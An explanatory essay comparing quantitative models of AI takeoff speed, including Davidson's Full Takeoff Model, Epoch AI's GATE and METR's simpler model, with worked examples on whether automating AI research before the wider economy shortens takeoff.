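In the model, AI speeds up research on chips and AI software but not research in other fields, such as medicine and energy, which leaves out one way broad automation could raise economic growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that this omission matters little at first, because doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once, whereas doubling the number of researchers only makes technology improve faster, which takes years to double output. Davidson acknowledges, however, that people eventually want new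 kinds of goods and not just more of the old ones, and that AI may face fewer technical and regulatory obstacles in research than in providing goods and services. If he is wrong, his model understates how much the wider economy could contribute to takeoff.

The Full Takeoff Model probably understates AI research's lead over the rest of the economy because it leaves out delays in adopting AI. In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it can do it and there are enough chips to run it. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research than in most other work, so realistic delays would probably weaken the money loop more than the software loop.

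Davidson also leaves out companies' incentives. When AI passes the 6% threshold, investment rises at rates he chose in advance, not because companies expect a profit. He calls these assumptions "hacky". The model also leaves out sudden breakthroughs, since capabilities always improve smoothly with effective compute. He puts the chance of a large jump in AI progress around the human level at about 6%.

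He adjusts his forecast for these gaps using his judgment. Compared with the random runs, he adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of possible jumps. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer because of delays in adopting AI, moving workers and gathering data.

### Objections

Most critics have argued that the model makes AI progress look too fast. The *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, published with Davidson's encouragement, gives five arguments for later median dates. Other readers have asked whether falling prices and unemployment would make further automation less profitable. If AI makes a service very cheap, the company that automates it may earn little, and displaced workers have less to spend. The model can't be used to answer this question, because its investment levels do not depend on profit.

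Some critics also distrust one of the model's most surprising results, that a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner. Davidson holds the compute needed for full automation fixed, for example at 10³⁶ FLOP, and widens the gap between it and the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks. The less capable AI then needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and starts helping to develop better AI earlier, and takeoff takes longer but ends at an earlier date.

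The argument holds within the model, but it assumes that people actually use the weaker AI, that displaced workers find useful work and that the list of tasks is fixed. If the economy kept creating new tasks that AI could not do, the 100% mark might keep moving further away. This matters less for AI research in the near term, because an AI company can use its own tools immediately and the tasks that lead to better AI need not be the ones that new industries create.

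The training requirement is an even larger source of disagreement, since it ranks first among the inputs and is estimated mostly from comparisons with the brain and evolution. In the comments on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's forum post presenting a draft of his report, one reader described a run with a much lower requirement than his. In that run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. The two-curve structure was the same, but research automation began many years earlier than in Davidson's version.

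### Which inputs are out of date

Davidson chose his inputs in 2022 and 2023. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the largest training run as of July 2022 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gives a guess of $10 to $20 billion for annual world spending on AI software. AI companies have since trained much larger models and spent far more, so anyone running the model today should start it from higher values.

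Davidson's estimate of software progress now looks too slow. He assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years when only people do the research. The studies that *GATE* cites found that the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, which is two to three times as fast. Davidson deliberately chose a slow rate because progress on a benchmark may be easier than progress towards AI that can do everything. That reason still applies, but it now has to account for a larger difference.

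The returns to research, r, depend on how fast research effort grew as well as on how fast progress was, so faster progress doesn't necessarily mean a higher r. In Davidson's source for software research, effort on language processing grew by 36% a year between 2012 and 2020. If that rate had continued, halving times of 9 to 16 months would imply an r of between 1.4 and 2.6. This is above his 1.25, but it doesn't allow for the difference between benchmarks and general AI. If research effort grew faster than 36%, r would be lower. Davidson estimates that doubling r to 2.5 would make takeoff faster and bring full automation forward by about three years.

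His upper limit of 5% on the share of research that AI could already automate is probably also out of date. If Clark is right that AI can now automate much of AI engineering, the share is well past that limit, though Clark does not say how much of all research this covers. The 1% limit for the wider economy is harder to judge, because companies may not yet be using AI for everything it could do.

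In Davidson's main runs, the median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043, and only one run in ten reaches that point before about 2030. With the lower training requirement, the median is around 2034. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast covers only AI research, which should be automated before the wider economy in a model where research is easier to automate. It would still be difficult to reproduce in the Full Takeoff Model without a training requirement much lower than 10³⁶ FLOP.

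## How do other takeoff models treat the two?

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI research has its own automation curve, and both automated research and a richer economy lead to better AI. Later models usually keep only part of this structure. Four of them, published between 2024 and 2026, differ on whether research has its own curve and on whether economic growth speeds up AI progress, and none has both features.

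### Two curves with a fixed pace of AI progress

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, come closest to Davidson's two curves. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to do them. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do at a given time. This one index determines both Φ, the share of tasks in producing goods and services that machines can do, and Γ, the share of research tasks they can do.

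Korinek and Suh's model differs from Davidson's in two important ways. It covers all research that raises productivity, including medicine and engineering as well as AI. The index rises at a rate they choose in advance, so neither better research nor a richer economy makes AI improve faster. They also lean towards the opposite order, with production automated before research, remarking that research may involve more complex tasks on average than production.

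Output and new ideas depend on people, L, and on capital, K, which includes the machines that do automated tasks:

Y = A × K_Y^Φ × L_Y^(1 − Φ)

yearly gain in A = A^θ × K_A^Γ × L_A^(1 − Γ)

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. The subscript Y marks capital and people in production, and the subscript A marks those in research. The exponent θ describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. If θ is positive, past discoveries help researchers make new ones. If it is negative, new discoveries become harder because researchers have already found the easy ones.

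Korinek and Suh show that growth becomes explosive, meaning that output in the model would reach infinity within a finite time, once

Γ / [(1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)] > 1

The table uses this condition to show the share of research tasks that machines must do before growth becomes explosive, for different shares of production tasks and values of θ.

| Share of production tasks automated | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 |
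|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80% | impossible |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | impossible |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

If θ is 0, the order of automation makes no difference to the threshold, because growth becomes explosive when the two shares add up to more than 100%. If ideas get harder to find, automating production matters more. At θ = −1, even complete automation of research would not be enough until machines did more than half of production. Korinek and Suh point out that sufficient automation of production always leads to explosive growth, however low θ and machines' share of research are, provided machines do at least some research. Automating production matters because the machines used in research come out of the economy's output. While people still do most of the work in production, extra machines add little to output, so the supply of research machines grows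 slowly.

The condition depends on the simplifying assumptions that people save a constant share of output, capital never wears out, and researchers cannot move into production. It also depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which removes the ceiling that Davidson and Tadepalli place on the gain from partial automation. Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy in which production tasks can be stronger complements, and growth still keeps accelerating. But they expect that fixed resources such as minerals would eventually limit both production and research, and they do not model this limit together with automated research.

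The bigger problem for comparing research with the wider economy is that the index is fixed. In Korinek and Suh's two main AGI scenarios, machines can do everything after 20 years or after 5. They chose those numbers to span an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A fixed pace is a reasonable simplification for studying wages, which mostly interested them, but it means that automating research earlier can bring forward the explosion in economic growth without bringing forward full automation.

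### Feedback through investment, with one curve

In *GATE*, the economy does affect AI progress, but one curve covers all work and AI does no research. Software efficiency, S, improves according to

growth rate of S = k × S^(−d) × I^λ

where I is the money spent on software research, λ is how much extra spending helps, d is how quickly progress gets harder and k is a constant. The equation for chip research has the same form. Neither equation includes labour, human or AI. Epoch AI's reasoning is that total spending is simpler to track, and that it becomes a better measure as AI replaces people in research.

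This seems right about who does the research but not about how much research the money buys. If AI could do a researcher's job for a hundredth of the salary, the same budget should pay for far more research. In *GATE*, k never changes, so the budget would buy no more than before. Users can choose a higher λ to represent more automated research, but λ is fixed for the whole simulation, so research cannot become more automated as AI improves. In a footnote, Epoch AI confirms that the current version does not allow AI to automate research.

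AI can therefore improve AI only by increasing investment. *GATE* treats investment in more detail than the Full Takeoff Model, in which Davidson sets investment growth in advance. An imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes to chips, AI research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize consumption over the long run, counting later consumption for less. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold, so investment in AI rises sharply years before AI produces much.

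Potlogea and Ho (2025) conclude in *AI and explosive growth redux* that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, cannot happen in Epoch AI's model. They say software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. This result comes from how Epoch AI wrote the research equations, so it is not evidence that software-driven takeoff is unlikely.

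The first results from *GATE* show how strong the money loop could be if little slowed it down. In them, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and the economy could grow 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world would within two decades have enough effective compute to automate most tasks.

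Growth also accelerates long before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho report that the economy could grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% a year requires automation of about 50% to 70%. They then add three assumptions that slow growth: companies ignore most of the wider benefits of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With these assumptions, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century.

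The default settings also produce some results that Epoch AI does not believe. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest announced, was worth $500 billion. The economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Adding the first two brakes lowers the initial investment only to about 15% of world output.

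Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation probably deserves more weight. In *GATE*, AI can do physical work without anyone having to build robots, so the model overstates what investors could earn from chips. Much of the growth comes from this investment, so the dates in *GATE* are weak evidence of when takeoff would happen. Epoch AI describes the model's predictions as conditional on its assumptions, not as forecasts, and recommends using it for broad patterns instead of exact numbers.

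### Models of AI research alone

The other two models leave out the wider economy. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The model separates coding from research taste, or judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Progress speeds up when coding is automated, and again when AI has better research taste than any human researcher.

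The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder. By the group's definition, a leading AI company has one when it would rather give up all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the group's shorthand of "full automation of coding", because the engineers could still be doing some useful work. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste speeds up AI development further. The last is superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

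The original version used METR's time horizons for coding to help estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder would need, and from that when it would arrive. It predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it projected a smaller AI speedup to research before that point.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In its next update, the project reported slightly earlier dates again, and somewhat more confidence in them because its model and evidence had improved. The two-year gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland is larger than the shift in either forecast, which suggests that the model still leaves a lot to judgement.

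A reason for caution comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026. Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found one that could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon come faster and faster. He built a model with eight parameters to see which conclusions would survive. It has one automation curve, for AI research:

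yearly gain in S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

As before, S is software efficiency and f is the share of tasks automated, but here only AI research tasks count. L is the number of human researchers and C is physical computation, so C × S is effective compute. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research gains from extra labour and extra computation, respectively, and β measures how quickly software progress gets harder. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and v is how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

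The term L / (1 − f) applies Davidson's minimum gain to human labour. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks so fast that they never delay the rest of the work, and that doing more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the maximum gain equals the minimum. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution, with ρ at about −2 for coding tasks. This makes the exponent in Davidson's formula about 1.5, compared with 3 in his best guess. Both models therefore assume stronger bottlenecks than the Full Takeoff Model.

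Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses from other models and from asking around:

- AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026.
- Software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year.
- Physical computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly.
- The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

His median date for 99% automation is in 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times what it is today, and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient.

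Most of that forecast seems to come from the current trend, not from feedback. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute to get from its January 2026 share to 99%. Effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year, a little more than one order of magnitude. At that pace, AI would reach 99% in late 2031 even if it never sped up research. In the full model, automation mainly makes up for slower growth in chips and staff after 2029 and for software progress getting harder.

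The fivefold growth of software efficiency is therefore a very important input. It means the computation needed for a given result halves about every five months, compared with 9 to 16 months in the studies that *GATE* cites. Kwa says his two main uncertainties are the measurement of algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks.

Automating labour also speeds up research less than one might expect. If α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, both within Kwa's ranges, going from 50% to 99% automation gives each remaining task 50 times as much human effort but makes research only about 2.2 times as fast. A year in which computation grows 2.6-fold makes research almost twice as fast.

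Kwa's model takes the growth of computation from a forecast set in advance. That growth depends on AI companies buying chips, which they pay for partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors who expect more revenue later. So the wider economy affects the result through the forecast, but the forecast does not change when AI automates more or less of the work outside AI research.

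In METR's note, Kwa says he spent only about 15 hours on the model and doubts that anyone could test it against earlier data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The model does not separate research taste from software engineering, so he presents it as a forecast of when AI research will be automated, not of how fast AI will improve afterwards. Superhuman research taste could make that later improvement much faster than the model implies.

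Despite these limits, Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His own model only partly supports this, because it uses a single smooth curve for automation. If choosing what to work on is much harder to automate than coding, the curve could be mostly right but miss a delay of many years in automating the last few percent.

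### The same advance in each model

Suppose that AI learned to do half of all AI research tasks but no other work. In the Full Takeoff Model, the AI Futures Model and METR's model, research would speed up and AI would improve faster. In *GATE*, almost nothing would happen, because AI researchers earn a tiny share of the world's wages and the model doesn't treat their work separately. In Korinek and Suh's model, Γ would rise slightly, since AI research is a small part of all research. Technology would improve a little faster, but the automation index would rise at the same pace.

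Now suppose that AI learned to do half of all office work but no AI research. In *GATE*, output would rise and the planner would invest much more in chips and research, so AI would improve faster. The effect would be weaker in the Full Takeoff Model, because spending on chips there speeds up only as much as the whole economy does. In Korinek and Suh's model, people would be richer but AI progress would not change. AI progress would also stay the same in METR's model and the AI Futures Model, unless someone revised the chip forecast by hand.

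Each model's assumptions therefore partly determine whether research or the economy drives takeoff. *GATE* cannot produce a software-driven takeoff without an enormous economic boom, and the research-only models cannot produce an economy-driven takeoff. A simulation in which research leads is informative only if the economy could have led instead, and only the Full Takeoff Model allows both outcomes. Even in that model, Davidson's assumptions that research is easier to automate and gets a large share of the world's chips favour research.

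Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some models borrow from others. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, and Epoch AI took the idea of the effective compute gap from Davidson. If a shared assumption is wrong, such as the link between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do, several forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

A model can still sensibly leave out the economy if research automation moves fast enough. Epoch AI notes in *GATE* that a chip factory often takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. If AI went from doing most research to far exceeding human researchers within a year, extra revenue could not buy many more chips in time. But Kwa's forecast covers more than six years, from early 2026 to 2032, which is long enough for companies to earn money from AI, build factories and use the new chips, perhaps more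 than once. Accounting for where the chips come from therefore matters more in his model than in a model of a one-year takeoff.

| Model | Automation curves | Feedback into AI progress | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | One for research on AI software and chips, one for all cognitive tasks | From research and from the economy | How companies would change their investment in response to profits |
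| Korinek and Suh (2024) | One for all research, one for production | None | Whether automating research or production first would make AI improve faster |
| *GATE* (2025) | One for the whole economy | From the economy, through investment | What happens if AI takes over AI research |
| AI Futures Model (2025, updated 2026) | Coding and research taste, both within AI research | From research | Whether other work is automated first, or how AI revenue affects the supply of chips |
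| METR's simpler model (2026) | One for AI research | From research | The same two things, and whether research taste takes longer to automate than coding |

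## How much does the order of the two curves change the speed of takeoff?

A small example, worked by hand, shows how much the order of automation can change the speed of takeoff. Most of its round numbers come from Davidson's report, but it is an illustration, not a forecast.

### A worked illustration

Suppose the share of economy-wide tasks AI can do rises in a straight line, as in *GATE*, from 20% to 100% over four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Each tenfold increase then adds 20 percentage points. Without help from AI, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so each tenfold increase takes two years and the full rise from 20% to 100% takes eight.

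The research curve gives the share f of research tasks that AI can do. AI makes progress 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is Davidson's minimum gain, up to a cap of 10 times. The cap has the same effect as leaving the last tenth of research to people. The research curve has the same slope as the economy's curve and either coincides with it or lies one order of magnitude ahead or behind.

Each step takes two years multiplied by the average of 1 − f over that step. If the curves coincide, AI's share of research rises from 20% to 40% during the first step, so the average of 1 − f is 0.7 and the step takes 1.4 years. Times in the table are in years.

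| Economy-wide tasks AI can do | No help from AI | Research one order of magnitude ahead | Equal curves | Research one order of magnitude behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 40% to 60% | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Whole crossing | 8 | 2.05 | 3.25 | 4.8 |

Takeoff lasts about 3.3 years when the two curves are equal. A research lead of one order of magnitude shortens it by a little over a third, to about 2.1 years, and a lag of the same size lengthens it by almost half, to about 4.8 years.

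Most of the saving comes early. The lead saves 0.4 years (nearly five months) during the first step. During the last step, it saves about 18 days, because research is by then close to its top speed in either case.

Effective compute would grow by an average of about 17-fold a year if the two curves were equal, 90-fold if the research curve were one order of magnitude ahead and 7-fold if it were one order of magnitude behind. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expected growth of more than 5-fold a year during takeoff and thought that 100-fold was possible. These growth rates cover most of that range. The example uses his inputs, so it doesn't confirm his estimate, but it suggests how much of his uncertainty could come from the order alone.

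A research lead also brings full automation forward by more than it shortens takeoff. If we start the clock one order of magnitude earlier, when AI can do none of the economy-wide tasks, full automation arrives after about 3.5 years with research ahead and 5.1 years with equal curves. Of the 1.6 years saved, 0.4 come before takeoff officially begins.

### A lower ceiling on the speed of research

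The cap of 10 may be too high if experiment compute is scarce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed on whether scarce compute would hold research back.

The next table repeats the calculation with research speed capped at 3 times what it would be without AI, and adds longer leads.

| Position of the research curve | Research tasks AI can do at the start of takeoff | Economy-wide tasks AI can do when it can do all research | Years, cap of 10 | Years, cap of 3 |
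|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude behind | 0% | Not reached during takeoff | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Equal | 20% | 100% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| One ahead | 40% | 80% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Two ahead | 60% | 60% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Three ahead | 80% | 40% | 0.9 | 2.7 |

With the lower cap of 3 times the unaided speed, a lead of one order of magnitude saves about nine months instead of fourteen. Extending the lead from two orders of magnitude to three saves only about a week, because research already reaches its top speed soon after takeoff starts. Crossing four orders of magnitude at that top speed takes 2.7 years, and no lead can make the crossing shorter than that. With a cap of 10, the minimum is 0.8 years.

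The cap has almost no effect if the automation of research lags that of the economy, because AI then does too little research to reach the cap until near the end. Scarce experiment compute therefore slows takeoff much more when research is automated first than when the economy is. The order still matters, because takeoff takes more than a year longer when research lags.

The length of the lead also determines how much work remains for people when AI can do all AI research. With a lead of one order of magnitude, AI can already do 80% of economy-wide tasks by then, and with a cap of 10 it learns to do the rest in about ten weeks. With a lead of three orders of magnitude, AI can do only 40% of economy-wide tasks at that point, and learning the rest takes about seven months with a cap of 10 and two years with a cap of 3.

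### Why takeoff looks slower on research tasks

In Davidson's random runs, the median takeoff lasts 4.3 years for research tasks and 2.9 years for economy-wide tasks, and the example shows why. With research one order of magnitude ahead, the two kinds of work progress as follows.

| Years since AI could do 20% of research tasks | Research tasks AI can do | Economy-wide tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
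| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 40% | 20% |
| 2.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 80% | 60% |
| 3.25 | 100% | 80% |
| 3.45 | 100% | 100% |

Research tasks take about 3.3 years to go from 20% to 100% automated, while economy-wide tasks take about 2.1. Research passes the 20% mark 1.4 years earlier, when AI is doing little of the research and progress is slow. The economy passes it when research is already 40% automated, and reaches 100% when progress is fastest, only ten weeks after research does.

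In this example, the crossing takes about 3.3 years on research tasks wherever the research curve lies, because the speed of progress depends only on how much of the research AI can do. If we start counting when AI can do 20% of research tasks, moving the curve changes only what the rest of the economy looks like at each later point. Davidson makes the same point in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, writing that the advantage of automating research first "goes away" if he counts from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks.

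If research is one order of magnitude behind, the comparison reverses, and the crossing takes 4.8 years on economy-wide tasks and 3.3 years on research tasks. Takeoff should therefore take longer on research tasks than on economy-wide tasks if research is ahead.

The full simulation shows the same slow start. In Davidson's random runs, the median time for software efficiency to double is 2.9 years when measured a decade before AI can do all cognitive tasks. It is still 1.2 years two years before that point, but only 0.2 years one year before. Measuring takeoff from a slightly earlier start therefore adds some of the slowest years.

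The two measures of takeoff length differ most, proportionally, in the fastest takeoffs. At the 1st percentile, takeoff lasts 0.3 years measured on economy-wide tasks and 0.9 years on research tasks, three times as long. At the 99th percentile, it lasts 28 and 30.7 years, a difference of about 10%. Davidson calculates the percentiles separately for each kind of task, so the two figures at a given percentile may come from different runs. But the pattern fits his explanation that in many of the fastest runs, AI has done much of the research before it can do 20% of the economy's tasks.

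Forecasts of takeoff can therefore differ by more than a year even when they predict the same events, because some measure takeoff by economy-wide tasks and others by research tasks. When AI is predicted to automate research first, counting economy-wide tasks gives a shorter takeoff.

### How the result depends on the other assumptions

The share of takeoff time that a lead saves depends on the length of the lead relative to the effective compute gap. If the gap were two orders of magnitude instead of four, a lead of one order of magnitude would be half the gap and would cut takeoff from 1.6 years to 0.6, saving more than 60%. If the gap were eight, the top of Davidson's range, the same lead would be an eighth of the gap and would cut takeoff from 6.5 years to 5.2, saving 20%.

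The example also uses Davidson's minimum gain from automation, which AI could exceed by getting more done on each task it takes over. The example tracks only the share of research tasks AI can do, which Tadepalli treats separately from AI's efficiency, or how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Suppose instead that AI were efficient enough to reach Davidson's maximum gain, which is the minimum gain cubed, and that the cap stayed at 10. The crossing would take about 0.9 years with research ahead, 1.4 with equal curves and 2.6 with research behind. Research's lead would shorten the crossing by only about six months compared with equal curves, because takeoff would be short in any case, but that is still a reduction of over a third.

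### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out two effects. Research gets harder as the easier ideas run out, which would lengthen takeoff, and a richer economy spends more on chips, which would shorten it. Both would probably make the order of the curves matter less.

Falling returns can be added in a simple way. Suppose that, without AI, human research effort grows just fast enough to keep progress at half an order of magnitude a year. If AI pushes progress ahead of that trend, it reaches the harder ideas sooner, and the speed becomes

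speed = 0.5 × m × 10^((0.5t − x) / r)

where t is the number of years since the start of takeoff, x is the number of orders of magnitude crossed by then, m is the gain from automation used above, with its cap of 10, and r is the returns to research. If progress is on trend, x equals 0.5t and the last term is 1. If it is ahead of the trend, the last term is less than 1 and slows it down.

Davidson's best guess for software is an r of 1.25, which means that a tenfold improvement takes about 6.3 times as much cumulative research. At that value, the crossing takes 5.6 years with research ahead, 5.9 with equal curves and 6.7 with research behind, so the lead shortens it by only about four months compared with equal curves. His estimate for chips is 5.2, which gives 2.9, 4.1 and 5.5 years, so there the lead shortens the crossing by more than a year.

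The result for software is so weak because the calculation caps the research speedup at tenfold. With an r of 1.25, software can then get at most 1.25 orders of magnitude ahead of its old trend before its growth returns to the old pace. In the Full Takeoff Model, the effective compute that runs AI researchers keeps growing, so research can keep speeding up. The capped calculation therefore probably makes takeoff too long if AI labour is what limits research, but it may be closer to the truth if experiments are the limit.

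The example overstates how much a research lead helps because it applies AI's gain in research to all growth in effective compute, including growth from spending more on chips. The money loop acts on this spending. Davidson estimates that, without AI's help, spending on chips accounts for roughly a quarter of the steady growth of the largest training run. Companies also gain about one of the four orders of magnitude by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to that run. Better research would not directly speed up either of these.

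Under Davidson's rule, automating the wider economy would speed up growth in training spending only slightly. If the world economy grew 10 percentage points a year faster, training spending would too, which adds about 0.04 orders of magnitude a year to the unaided pace of 0.5. The effect would be larger if investors put a growing share of the extra income into chips.

Extra income also takes time to become computing power. If a new chip factory needs about two years to start production, one begun when AI could do 20% of economy-wide tasks would open around the end of the 2.1-year takeoff with research automation ahead, too late to matter much. In the 4.8-year takeoff with research automation behind, it would open before the halfway point, and its chips could shorten the rest.

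## If AI research is automated first, can software progress alone drive takeoff?

The worked example put a fixed cap on how much AI could speed up research. But once AI can do every research task, the cap may rise as software improves, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Takeoff could then continue without new chips or extra income from the wider economy. Whether it does depends mainly on r, the returns to software research.

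### More researchers on the same chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start at the point where AI can do all AI research, and assume that the stock of chips stays the same from then on. A company could then run a very large number of AI researchers, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. In early 2025, the chips used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

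Each of these copies might do less work than one human researcher. The first AI to match human experts may need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. If so, ten million copies would do only the work of a few thousand people. Better software would quickly shorten that time, though. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and they guess that the extra researchers could cut that doubling time to a month or two.

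After this initial jump, progress could speed up or slow down. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 automated researchers, who need a month to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run 2,000. If the second doubling takes 2,000 researcher-months, the 2,000 researchers finish it in a month and progress stays steady. If it takes 4,000, they need two months. If it takes only 1,400, they need three weeks. Progress therefore speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

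The returns to software research, r, express the same condition. Software doubles r times whenever cumulative research doubles, so in suitable units

S = Q^r

where S is the level of software and Q is all the research done so far. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S, so Q grows by an amount proportional to S each month. The growth rate of software is then

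growth rate of S = r × S / Q = r × Q^(r − 1)

As research accumulates, this rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r is 1 and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table continues the example with 1,000 researchers.

| r | Work for the second doubling (researcher-months) | Days for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2,690 | 30, 41, 55, 74 |
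| 1 | 2,000 | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 1,780 | 30, 27, 24, 22 |
| 3 | 1,260 | 30, 19, 12, 8 |

Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below 1. With an r of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025, including the gains from more and better chips.

If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good within a finite time. Eth and Davidson don't expect this, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. They see no reason for the limit to be only slightly above human ability.

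### Duplicated effort

The example assumes that 2,000 researchers get twice as much done as 1,000. In practice, researchers who work at the same time often have the same ideas or wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include this effect, along with the need for experiments:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

monthly gain in S = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

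L is the amount of AI labour, which is proportional to the level of software, S, and C is experiment compute, which stays fixed. The exponent α measures how much research gains from extra labour, λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Software's growth rate is proportional to S^(αλ − β), so it rises only if αλ is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden define r as αλ/β, so progress still accelerates only if r exceeds 1, but duplication lowers r. If r would be 1.5 without duplication, a λ of 0.6 reduces it to 0.9, and progress slows.

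Economists estimate r from historical data by comparing software progress with growth in the number of human researchers, who also duplicated each other's work. These estimates therefore already account for some duplication, and adjusting for it again would make r too low.

Duplication also makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ. At those values, if r is 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, instead of 63%. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last, instead of 35%.

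It also makes faster researchers more valuable than additional ones. At the same median values, replacing each researcher with 30 copies makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while making each researcher think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people do, because copies can share what they know directly.

### Estimates of r

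The estimate most relevant to modern AI comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition. Like Davidson's 2023 estimate, it compares gains in training efficiency with the growth of research. It covers 2012 to 2022 and gives a central value for r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central values for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

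These figures measure efficiency and mostly leave out improvements that let AI do new things. They also leave out gains from work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson think each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 but make more adjustments, including some for the effects of a fixed stock of chips.

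| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, not only cheaper | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and similar work add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, on which they could find new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

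The final estimate of r has a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that r is above 1 when AI takes over research.

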